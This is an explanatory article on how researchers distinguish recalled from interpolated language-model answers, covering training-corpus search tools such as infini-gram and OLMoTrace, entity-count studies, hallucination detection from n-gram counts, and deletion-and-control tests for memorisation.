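# Telling Whether a Single Language Model Answer Is Recalled or Interpolated

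## What it means for an answer to be recalled or interpolated

A large language model, a program that writes by continuing the text a user supplies, will readily and correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden." It is harder to tell how the model produced that answer, because different processes could lead to the same word. The fact may have appeared so often in the training text that the model stored it. Or the model may have stored nothing about Lindgren and may answer "Sweden" because people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. Or it may be picking a country more or less at random.

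*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers studying how models retrieve facts had treated correct completions as retrieved facts. Some are inferences from a name, as when a model gives South Korea as the citizenship of Kye Ji-Su, an unknown person. Others have even less to do with the person. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "London" often follows "was born in". The paper introduces a dataset called PRISM to separate these cases, which a reader who could distinguish them would trust to different degrees.

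### How a model arrives at a word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it works through its training corpus, which is all the text its developers train it on. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as an approximation of the distribution of text in its corpus. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into a model that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

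Training does not record where the model learned something. A sentence that occurs ten thousand times and a pattern shared by a million different sentences both change the same weights.

To write an answer, the model chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

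If a model gives "Stock" a probability of 0.5 and "holm" after it a probability of 0.9, "Stockholm" gets 0.45. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, points out that a high probability does not show that an answer is stored. Memorised text tends to get high probability, but plenty of text that the model has not memorised does too.

The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a series of layers, often dozens. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the coming answer will be right.

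### Recall, interpolation and guesses

Recall means producing an answer that the training corpus stated and the model stored. The model can repeat the text verbatim or state the fact in new words. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for verbatim recall by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. It tests for recall of facts by asking the model about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents. Models very often learned the facts without memorising any document that contained them, so a model's failure to quote a source is poor evidence that it never stored the fact.

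A model interpolates when it generalises from similar training examples to produce an answer it did not store as such. If even the nearest examples are very different, this is usually called extrapolation. Guessing a birthplace from a surname is a crude example of interpolation, and arithmetic is a better one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The rule for the last digit came from a memorised table of one-digit sums, so the model computed the answer from parts it had recalled. Many longer answers probably also combine recall and computation.

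A guess is an answer of the right type with no stable support in what the model learned, so it changes when the question is reworded, and sometimes even when the same question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without its usual chat format, and it wrote "Pickleball".

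There is no sharp line between guessing and interpolating. "Pickleball" is a sport, so the model generalised from similar sentences, but it had nothing that tied that answer to Batkin. Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't rule out a guess. A model might answer "London" every time someone asks where Adam Doe "was born", then name another city when asked where Doe "is originally from".

### How near is near?

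The definition of interpolation depends heavily on the word "similar", which is hard to make precise. In school mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate a value between two known points. The standard extension to many dimensions uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the known points. On a sheet of paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Estimating the value at a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

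*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition to data points that each consist of many numbers. It draws on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the known points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 6 × 10^27 for d = 200.

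Real data behaved in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image classifier's internal representations of a large photograph collection, each made up of 512 numbers, and kept only some of the numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the million training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. A language model's hidden states each contain thousands of numbers, so by this definition nearly every new question would require extrapolation, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the general conclusion, arguing that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary.

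Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the raw count of numbers overstates how many dimensions the data occupy. For example, if two training points lie on a line, any point between them is inside their hull. But if two artificial neurons each respond most strongly at one place along the line, and their responses are plotted against each other, the points in between form a curve that bends away from the straight segment joining the training points, so they fall outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-number final layer of small image classifiers to 8 or 4 numbers with hardly any loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space.

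Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to hidden simplicity. They argued that the relevant space is the smallest flat one containing the data, and that even a thin curve can wind through many flat dimensions. Both sides are right about the geometry, but they measure in different spaces. Another of Bonnasse-Gahot's results is more useful here: closeness to training examples predicted correct classification better than being inside the hull did. These were small image classifiers, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but there too, anyone who describes an answer as interpolated has to choose a measure of similarity.

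The choice of distance measure matters for text. "Astrid Lindgren was born in" shares most of its words with "Astrid Lindgren was buried in", but is closer in meaning to "the birthplace of the woman who wrote *Pippi Longstocking*". The cut-off for counting an answer as recalled is also a choice. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) counts a generated picture as memorised when its distance to the nearest training picture falls below a threshold. The threshold sits in the gap between two peaks in the distribution of distances, but Pham set a much stricter one for pictures of churches after inspecting the results by eye.

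Two other uses of the word "interpolation" cause confusion. In machine-learning theory, a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error. This describes the model's fit to that data, not its answer to a new question. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "interpolation" for something like muscle memory. They suggest that a model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through another, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern.

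### Three questions about one answer

Studies of recall often run together questions that need separate evidence:

1. Is the answer in the training corpus?
2. Would the model still give it if that text were not there?
3. Which computation produced it?

An example from *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) shows how different tests for recall can disagree. A model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". If that exact sentence is in the corpus, a search will find it, and the searcher might well report recall. But if the sentence were deleted and the model retrained, it would very probably still write "John Doe", because English commonly uses that name for unidentified people. In that case, the model did not depend on the sentence according to the removal test, which researchers formalise as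 counterfactual memorisation. The computation behind the answer may just be a habit of filling a gap with a common placeholder name.

An answer can be recalled even if it survives the removal of a document that states it. If someone deletes one document that gives Lindgren's birthplace, the model will still answer "Sweden", because many other documents also give it. Whether an answer survives depends on whether someone removes one sentence, one document or every statement of the fact. It also depends on the standard of comparison. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has memorised a string only if it recollects the string better than general knowledge of the language could ever allow.

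A model can use more than one computation to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it wrote "Austin". Inside the model they found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real. They also found a shortcut operating alongside this route, so on this evidence the model both recalled the answer and worked it out. Such evidence is hard to get, as the researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

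### Provenance and truth

Both recalled and interpolated answers can be true or false. The examples here are illustrations, not outputs from any experiment.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | "Albert Einstein's birthday is 14 March", a fact that countless documents state | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", a common misconception, or "the Solar System has nine planets", which textbooks taught until 2006 |
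| **Interpolated** | "48,317 + 26,594 = 74,911", a sum that probably appears nowhere in the corpus | "Tove Jansson was born in Sweden", an inference from the name of a Finnish author whose birthplace was Helsinki |

As Kalai and colleagues note, a large corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and a model with excellent recall will repeat them. Interpolation works well for things that follow rules, such as addition, so a model can get a new sum right. It works badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a model that has not stored a birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Recall can draw on much more training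 text when a fact is well attested, meaning that many independent documents state it.

### What each test needs

Whether anyone can investigate an answer depends on what the model's owner lets them see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels: black-box (questions and outputs), grey-box (some internals, such as token probabilities or hidden states) and white-box (full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it, that is, train it further on new examples). Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define the levels differently in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, where grey-box access means logs and prompts from a deployed system, and white-box access includes the training data. Because the definitions vary, it is safer to name the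 materials available than the level of access.

| Material available | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Repeat, reword or alter the question and compare the answers |
| Token probabilities | Measure the model's confidence; compare a passage with unseen text |
| Weights | Train probes on hidden states; trace the computation and interfere with it |
| Training corpus | Search for the answer |
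| Weights and corpus | Estimate which training examples influenced the answer |
| Corpus, training code and enough computing power | Retrain the model with text removed |

The models that people most want to ask about tend to be at the top of this table. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), outsiders can only query the most powerful models, though they sometimes get probabilities along with the answers. These probabilities are becoming harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that they are unavailable for reasoning models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

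Training corpora are even scarcer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, lists training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Researchers who need a known corpus use a few fully open model families such as OLMo and Apertus, as *Represented but misread* (2026) did. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), written by Apertus's own developers, says that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than models whose developers release only the weights. Much of the best evidence about recall therefore comes from models much less capable than the ones most people use.

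### Reading a detector's score

Most of these tests produce a score, and researchers usually report how well it separates two groups. One measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores seven answers, with higher scores meaning "more likely recalled". The three recalled answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the four interpolated answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The recalled answer has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one recalled and one interpolated answer, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

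Classifying a single answer requires a cut-off. At 0.6, the detector flags two recalled answers but also mistakenly flags one of the four interpolated answers, so the false-positive rate is 25%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 flags all three recalled answers but raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

Even with a low false-positive rate, a test for training data can be wrong about most of the passages it flags if few of the tested passages were in the training corpus. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) presents a method for detecting, from outputs alone, whether a passage was in a model's training corpus. On commercial models, it detected an average of 42% of the passages that were in the corpus, at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 passages were in the corpus, the method would flag 42 of them and 45 of the other 900, so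 a flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If 500 were in the corpus, it would flag 210 correctly and 25 by mistake, so a flag would be right about 89% of the time.

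## Searching the training text for the answer

When the training corpus is available, you can search it to check whether it contained an answer. A modern corpus holds trillions of tokens, too many to read through for every query, so search tools sort the whole corpus once in advance.

### How a suffix array works

The sorted index is a suffix array. A suffix is whatever runs from some position in a text to its end, so a text has as many suffixes as positions. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate the idea with the string "aabaca". Its six suffixes, in alphabetical order, are:

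| Order | Suffix | Starts at character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Wherever a string occurs in the text, a suffix begins with it, and sorting puts all those suffixes next to each other. To count the letter "a", a program only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only row 4 begins with "ac", so "ac" occurs once, at character 4.

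The program finds the right rows much as a person looks up a word in a paper dictionary. It checks the middle row, decides which half must contain the string, and repeats this on that half. Each step halves the number of rows left, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, does this with tokens instead of letters. It uses two bytes to store each token and five to store its place in the sorted order. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took up about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in about two days. A table of counts for every five-token sequence in the same corpus would need 28 terabytes and could not count longer sequences. Infini-gram counts a string of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average, and its indexes of four open corpora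 cover a total of 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different structure, an FM-index, to search web text for questions from AI benchmarks and find the pages they appeared on.

### OLMoTrace, step by step

A reader could use an engine like this to look up phrases from an answer one at a time. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its fully open OLMo models, does this for the whole answer. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, including the post-training data.

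The tool first finds the maximal matching spans, which are the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus. A span may not start or end mid-word or run past the end of a sentence, and the tool ignores any span inside a longer one. For example, if "was built for the 1962 World Fair" matches, then "built for the 1962" is not a separate match.

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 spans, but OLMoTrace needs only one basic lookup for each starting position. It looks up the entire remainder of the answer from that position. The corpus hardly ever contains all of that text, but the lookup still finds where it would fall in the sorted list of corpus suffixes. One of the two neighbouring suffixes must share the longest opening with the text, so OLMoTrace compares the text with both to find the longest match from that position.

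The second step ranks the spans by rarity. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. In an invented example, five common tokens that each make up a fiftieth of the corpus give a product of about 1 in 300 million. Three rare tokens at 1 in 100,000 each give 1 in a thousand trillion, so the shorter span ranks higher. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. The developers first tried keeping the longest spans, but these led to less relevant documents.

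Next, the tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and snippets from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that gives a document a higher score for sharing words with the query, especially words that few other documents contain. Brighter highlights in the answer mark the spans with more relevant documents.

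The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds when Liu and colleagues timed them on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. A human expert rated the top documents that an early version of the tool returned for the same conversations, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The developers then switched to GPT-4o as the judge, which gave the same version slightly lower scores of 1.73 and 1.28. After they used its ratings to tune the settings, the final version scored 1.82 and 1.50. By GPT-4o's ratings, about 63% of the first documents were at least on the right topic.

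### What a match is worth

Even a perfect relevance score would show only that a document covers the same topic as the answer. Liu and colleagues say users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. They think overlapping text likely influenced the answer, but they call this a heuristic and do not test it.

Short matches are weak evidence of recall because they are very common even in text that nobody copied from the corpus. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues indexed 360 billion tokens from a public corpus called the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped too much with a held-out set of human writing. At each point in the held-out writing, they measured how much of the text immediately before it also occurred in the index. The median was six tokens. A six-token match between a model's answer and a corpus more than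 ten times the size of the Pile index is therefore to be expected even without copying. A long match that contains rare words is much better evidence, but it might still be a stock phrase or a list in a fixed order. To find out whether a model could have produced such a passage without having seen it, researchers need a comparison with unseen text.

Another OLMoTrace example shows why finding text in the training data does not prove that the model recalled it. An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One step was to calculate that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found that calculation, word for word, in the post-training data. The search would return the same result whether the model had stored that line or had learned the method from thousands of similar calculations and worked this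 one out.

A match is also weak evidence that an answer is true, because a popular falsehood would produce just as many matches. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. A reader who follows the link can judge whether the page is reliable.

The opposite error, missing a fact that is in the corpus, is probably more common, because an exact search misses paraphrases. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, had GPT-4o pick out key phrases from three sets of questions and searched about 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama for them. In one set, NQ-Open, 55% of the phrases never occurred in the corpus, including "completion of tower of london". A corpus of that size, which includes Wikipedia,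 presumably contains information about when the Tower of London was finished, but in different words.

Many ordinary word sequences are also missing from the corpus, including 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models must generalise much more often than people commonly assume. They are right about how models read questions, since models clearly cope with wording they have never seen. But this doesn't show that models generalise to reach the answers, because a model can read a question in unfamiliar words and respond with a fact it stored.

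### Counting facts instead of strings

With short answers, the difficulty is instead that most matches are irrelevant. "Sweden" occurs very often in any large corpus, and almost none of those occurrences concern Astrid Lindgren. It is more useful to search for passages that connect the subject of the question with the answer.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues identified the people, places and other entities in questions and in training documents, and compared how often those entities appeared with how well models answered. According to Zhang and colleagues, accuracy fell for entities that were rare in the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues call this relationship causal, but establishing that requires removing the relevant documents and retraining the model, not just counting. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a simpler proxy for an entity's frequency and found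 that they too correlated with models' ability to recall facts.

Both measures are rough. Page views are not training data, and name searches are unreliable because names are ambiguous and writers often avoid repeating them. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) dealt with the naming problem by labelling the corpus before training on it. They divided English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, into 10.5 million chunks, each a passage that the model processes separately, and recorded which entities each chunk mentions. The labels come from Wikipedia's own links, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, the labels correctly distinguish "Buffalo" the football team from "Buffalo" the city.

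To compare the labels with string search, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each chunk mentioned the entity. Retrieving by label found more correct chunks than string search for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the string search method. At least 97% of the chunks retrieved by label were correct, even when the researchers retrieved a large number. For a search on an entity's exact name, the figure fell to 84%. Adding nicknames and ignoring capital letters to catch more paraphrases let in many more false mentions and lowered the figure to 27%.

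The researchers also trained 12 small models on the labelled text, the largest with about a billion weights, and tested them on PopQA, the question set from Mallen and colleagues. The number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. This is some of the best evidence that frequent mention in the training text helps a model store a fact, but it is only a correlation, and a loose guide to any single answer. LMEnt models answered only 66% of the questions correctly when the subject and answer appeared together often. Between checkpoints saved during training, the billion-weight model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 chunks and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000.

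The wording of the training text may explain some of this. Among facts that appeared in more than ten chunks, those the model got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that referred to both entities by name, rather than as "he" or "the 47th president". The gap was widest for the most frequent facts. Counting all mentions equally misses this difference.

Labelling also takes a lot of computing time. Two of the three sources of labels took five days to run on eight high-end graphics processors. At the same rate, labelling OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens on that hardware would take more than 17 years.

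### Can counts flag wrong answers?

If models do worse on rare facts, a low count in the training text might be a sign that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with plain string counts, which take much less work to produce than labels. They used RedPajama-INCITE, an open model that comes in sizes of 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and searched its training corpus, leaving out a small collection of books for copyright reasons.

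The models answered questions from three sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions with no supporting text, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. For each question, the researchers counted how often every run of one to five tokens occurs in the corpus, and averaged the counts for each length. They also counted the key phrases, the one- and two-token runs in the model's answer, and the whole answer. In a second version, they divided each run's count by the count of the same run without its last token, which estimates how predictable that last token is.

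On the two sets without passages, the counts for the question gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA they had no measurable relationship with accuracy, which makes sense because the model could read the answer in the passage. The average log-probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens was a better single predictor on all three sets.

Answers that were more common in the training text were more likely to be right, but only up to a certain frequency. The most frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or templated patterns. If a model gives "London" as Adam Doe's birthplace, searching for "London" alone would also return thousands of hits, but they wouldn't show that the answer is right. The exception was CoQA, where a frequent answer was a strong sign of a correct one, at least when only an exact match with the reference answer counted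 as correct.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, with and without the counts. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier of each kind, using the first version of the counts, with the standard deviation over five runs. "Exact" means an answer had to match a reference answer exactly to count as right, and "partial" means it only had to overlap enough in wording.

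| Model and marking | Questions | Log-probability alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact | TriviaQA | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.782 ± 0.021 |
| 7B, exact | NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.752 ± 0.069 |
| 7B, exact | CoQA | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |
| 7B, partial | TriviaQA | 0.745 ± 0.013 | 0.753 ± 0.013 |
| 7B, partial | NQ-Open | 0.521 ± 0.026 | 0.652 ± 0.023 |
| 7B, partial | CoQA | 0.654 ± 0.014 | 0.669 ± 0.009 |
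| 3B, partial | TriviaQA | 0.730 ± 0.012 | 0.749 ± 0.008 |
| 3B, partial | NQ-Open | 0.602 ± 0.032 | 0.584 ± 0.027 |
| 3B, partial | CoQA | 0.666 ± 0.010 | 0.667 ± 0.017 |

On TriviaQA and CoQA, the counts add at most two percentage points. The improvement on NQ-Open is larger, but its size depends on the comparison. With exact marking, the counts raised the accuracy of one decision tree (a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests) from 0.552 to 0.733, a gain of 18 points. The strongest baseline, a cut-off on log-probability, reached 0.642, so the gain over it is 9 points, or 11 if one picks the best tree after seeing the results. The error bars are also very wide. Every accuracy reported for this setting is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/165, as five runs on 33 test answers each would produce.

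With partial marking, the 7B model's improvement on NQ-Open is larger and the error bars are much narrower, so it is probably not due to sampling noise, but it may have little to do with knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues examined one of the trees, they found a branch that had isolated 57 wrong answers. The examples they give from it consist entirely of "Q:", because the model had started writing another question instead of answering. Detecting this is useful, but a one-line rule could do it. The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole improvement. With the 3B model, adding counts to the classifiers made the best result on NQ-Open slightly worse.

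Zhang and colleagues describe counts as weak alone and modestly useful alongside log-probability, which seems fair for the 7B model. Their counts also miss paraphrases. A count of passages that connect the subject with the answer, as in LMEnt, might be a better warning sign, but this experiment did not include one.

### When outsiders cannot search the corpus

For most widely used models, nobody outside the company can run these searches. Some commercial products offer a limited substitute. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can compare its suggestions with public code on GitHub and block or label those that match. Google's Gemini API can cut an answer short and give "recitation" as the reason. These filters are designed to catch copied text, so they are little help with a fact stated in new words. Even when a suggestion matches public code, the model may not have learned it from there.

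A dispute over a recent proof shows how much remains unknown even when experts can see what an answer is built on. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reported on OpenAI's AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof passed their tests, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

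That is a complaint about credit, and the committee makes no claim about training data. A proof can rest mathematically on earlier work whether the system learned that work in training, looked it up while writing the proof, or arrived at the same ideas another way. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training corpus to see whether the earlier papers are in it. Finding them there would show only that the system could have learned the work in training.

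When researchers can't search the training text, some ask questions whose answers have never been published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju began with a problem he had solved but never written up, then collected similar unpublished results from colleagues. In September 2026, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. The models could hardly have recalled the solutions, though they may well have recalled the methods. This approach works only when the tester can choose the question, so it can't show whether a model recalled or interpolated an answer it has already given about a published fact.

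## Testing whether reproduced text was memorised or merely predictable

Searching a model's training corpus can show that it contains a passage the model wrote, but not that the model memorised the passage. The text may be so predictable that a fluent model would write it without having seen it. A useful test compares the probability the model gives the passage with the probability it would have given if it had never trained on it. Researchers have measured the second probability by deleting text from the training data and retraining, and have estimated it from how a model handles similar text it never saw.

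### Text that models complete after its deletion

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; a different group from the makers of infini-gram) tested whether a model could reproduce text that had been deleted from its training data. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, had it always choose the most probable next token, and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of those sequences, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

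Much of the text that survived deletion was website boilerplate. A genealogy site, for example, prints the same invitation to join its community on the page for every surname. Deleting the sentence for one surname leaves the others in place, and the new model only has to copy the name from the prompt. The surviving text also included citations in a fixed format and a standard definition of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one.

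They also tried a much harsher filter that deleted any stretch of text sharing five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the corpus, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model recreated a distinctive passage without either a near-copy in the training data or an obvious pattern to follow.

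The 40% figure is mostly due to close copies that the deletion left behind, so it does not mean that models could have predicted two-fifths of their memorised text from a general knowledge of English. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single length of overlap can define which text was in the corpus and which was not. They also fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a new text, each with different tokens replaced at random. Even with half the tokens replaced in each copy, a model with only half a billion weights learned to reproduce the original, although no copy contained more than short fragments of it.

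### Comparing with text the model never saw

Retraining a large model to check each answer is impractical. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the finished model, its token probabilities and comparable text that was not in its training data.

They begin with a deliberately silly case, in which they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct 50-token passages and asked it to repeat them. It exactly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training corpus, which could look like strong evidence of memorisation, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages it had never seen. The model was copying from the prompt. Comparing the results with those for unseen text shows that the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation, even if nobody knows how the model produced it. This is useful because the reason may be much harder to spot in more realistic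 tests.

The test starts with a candidate, the passage that someone suspects the model of having memorised. The investigator gives the model the text just before it, and calculates the probability that the model would continue with the candidate word for word. This probability is the candidate's score. The investigator then collects controls, which are passages from the same kind of source, with the same length and format, that cannot have been in the training corpus. Usually this means text from after the corpus was collected. Each control gets a score in exactly the same way. With N controls, the result is

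p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A small p means hardly any unseen text was as easy for the model to produce as the candidate. If p is no larger than the false-positive rate chosen in advance, the investigator counts the candidate as memorised.

With 99 controls, p is one plus the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate, divided by 100. At a false-positive rate of 5%, at most four controls can score that high, so the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. If the five highest controls score 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a candidate that scores 0.03 passes, because four controls score higher and p is 5/100. A candidate that scores exactly 0.02 ties with the fifth control, so p is 6/100 and it fails. The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be. With only 18, even a candidate that beats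 them all gets a p of 1/19, or 5.3%, so no candidate can pass at 5%.

This is a conformal test, and its guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the candidate were another unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking, so it would land in the top five of 100 only 5% of the time. The test assumes that the candidate and controls differ only in whether they were in the corpus, and it needs no assumptions about how language models distribute probability.

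It is hard to find controls that closely match the candidates. If control articles from 2024 contain more unfamiliar names than candidate articles from 2022, they will be harder to predict even if the model memorised neither set, and the test will too readily classify the candidates as memorised. Conversely, a new article may quote an old one that was in the corpus, which makes the control easier to predict and can cause the test to miss memorised candidates.

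The controls are chosen blindly, but a reader who tests a passage because the model has just produced it has selected it for being easy to produce. The 5% guarantee does not cover a passage chosen that way. The guarantee also applies to each test separately, so an investigator who checked 1,000 unseen passages at 5% should expect up to 50 false alarms.

### How much reproduced text is predictable

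Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on Wikipedia with the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the corpus, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage, always selected the most probable next token, and checked whether the output matched the next 10 or the next 50 tokens exactly.

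| Length of the ending | Reproduced from training passages | Rate for unseen controls | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The model correctly reproduces 10-token endings of text it never saw often enough to account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length, but the comparison can't identify which cases these are. For 50-token endings, the control rate comes from a single passage, which was found to contain training text, so the true share of false positives is even lower.

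The researchers also scored the endings by probability instead of checking for an exact match. Short endings are easier to reproduce but provide less evidence of memorisation, so the researchers had to require a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token ending to keep false positives rare. For a 50-token ending, about 1 in 110,000 was enough, because unseen text of that length almost never scored that high. After subtracting a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 2.64% of the 50-token endings counted as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings.

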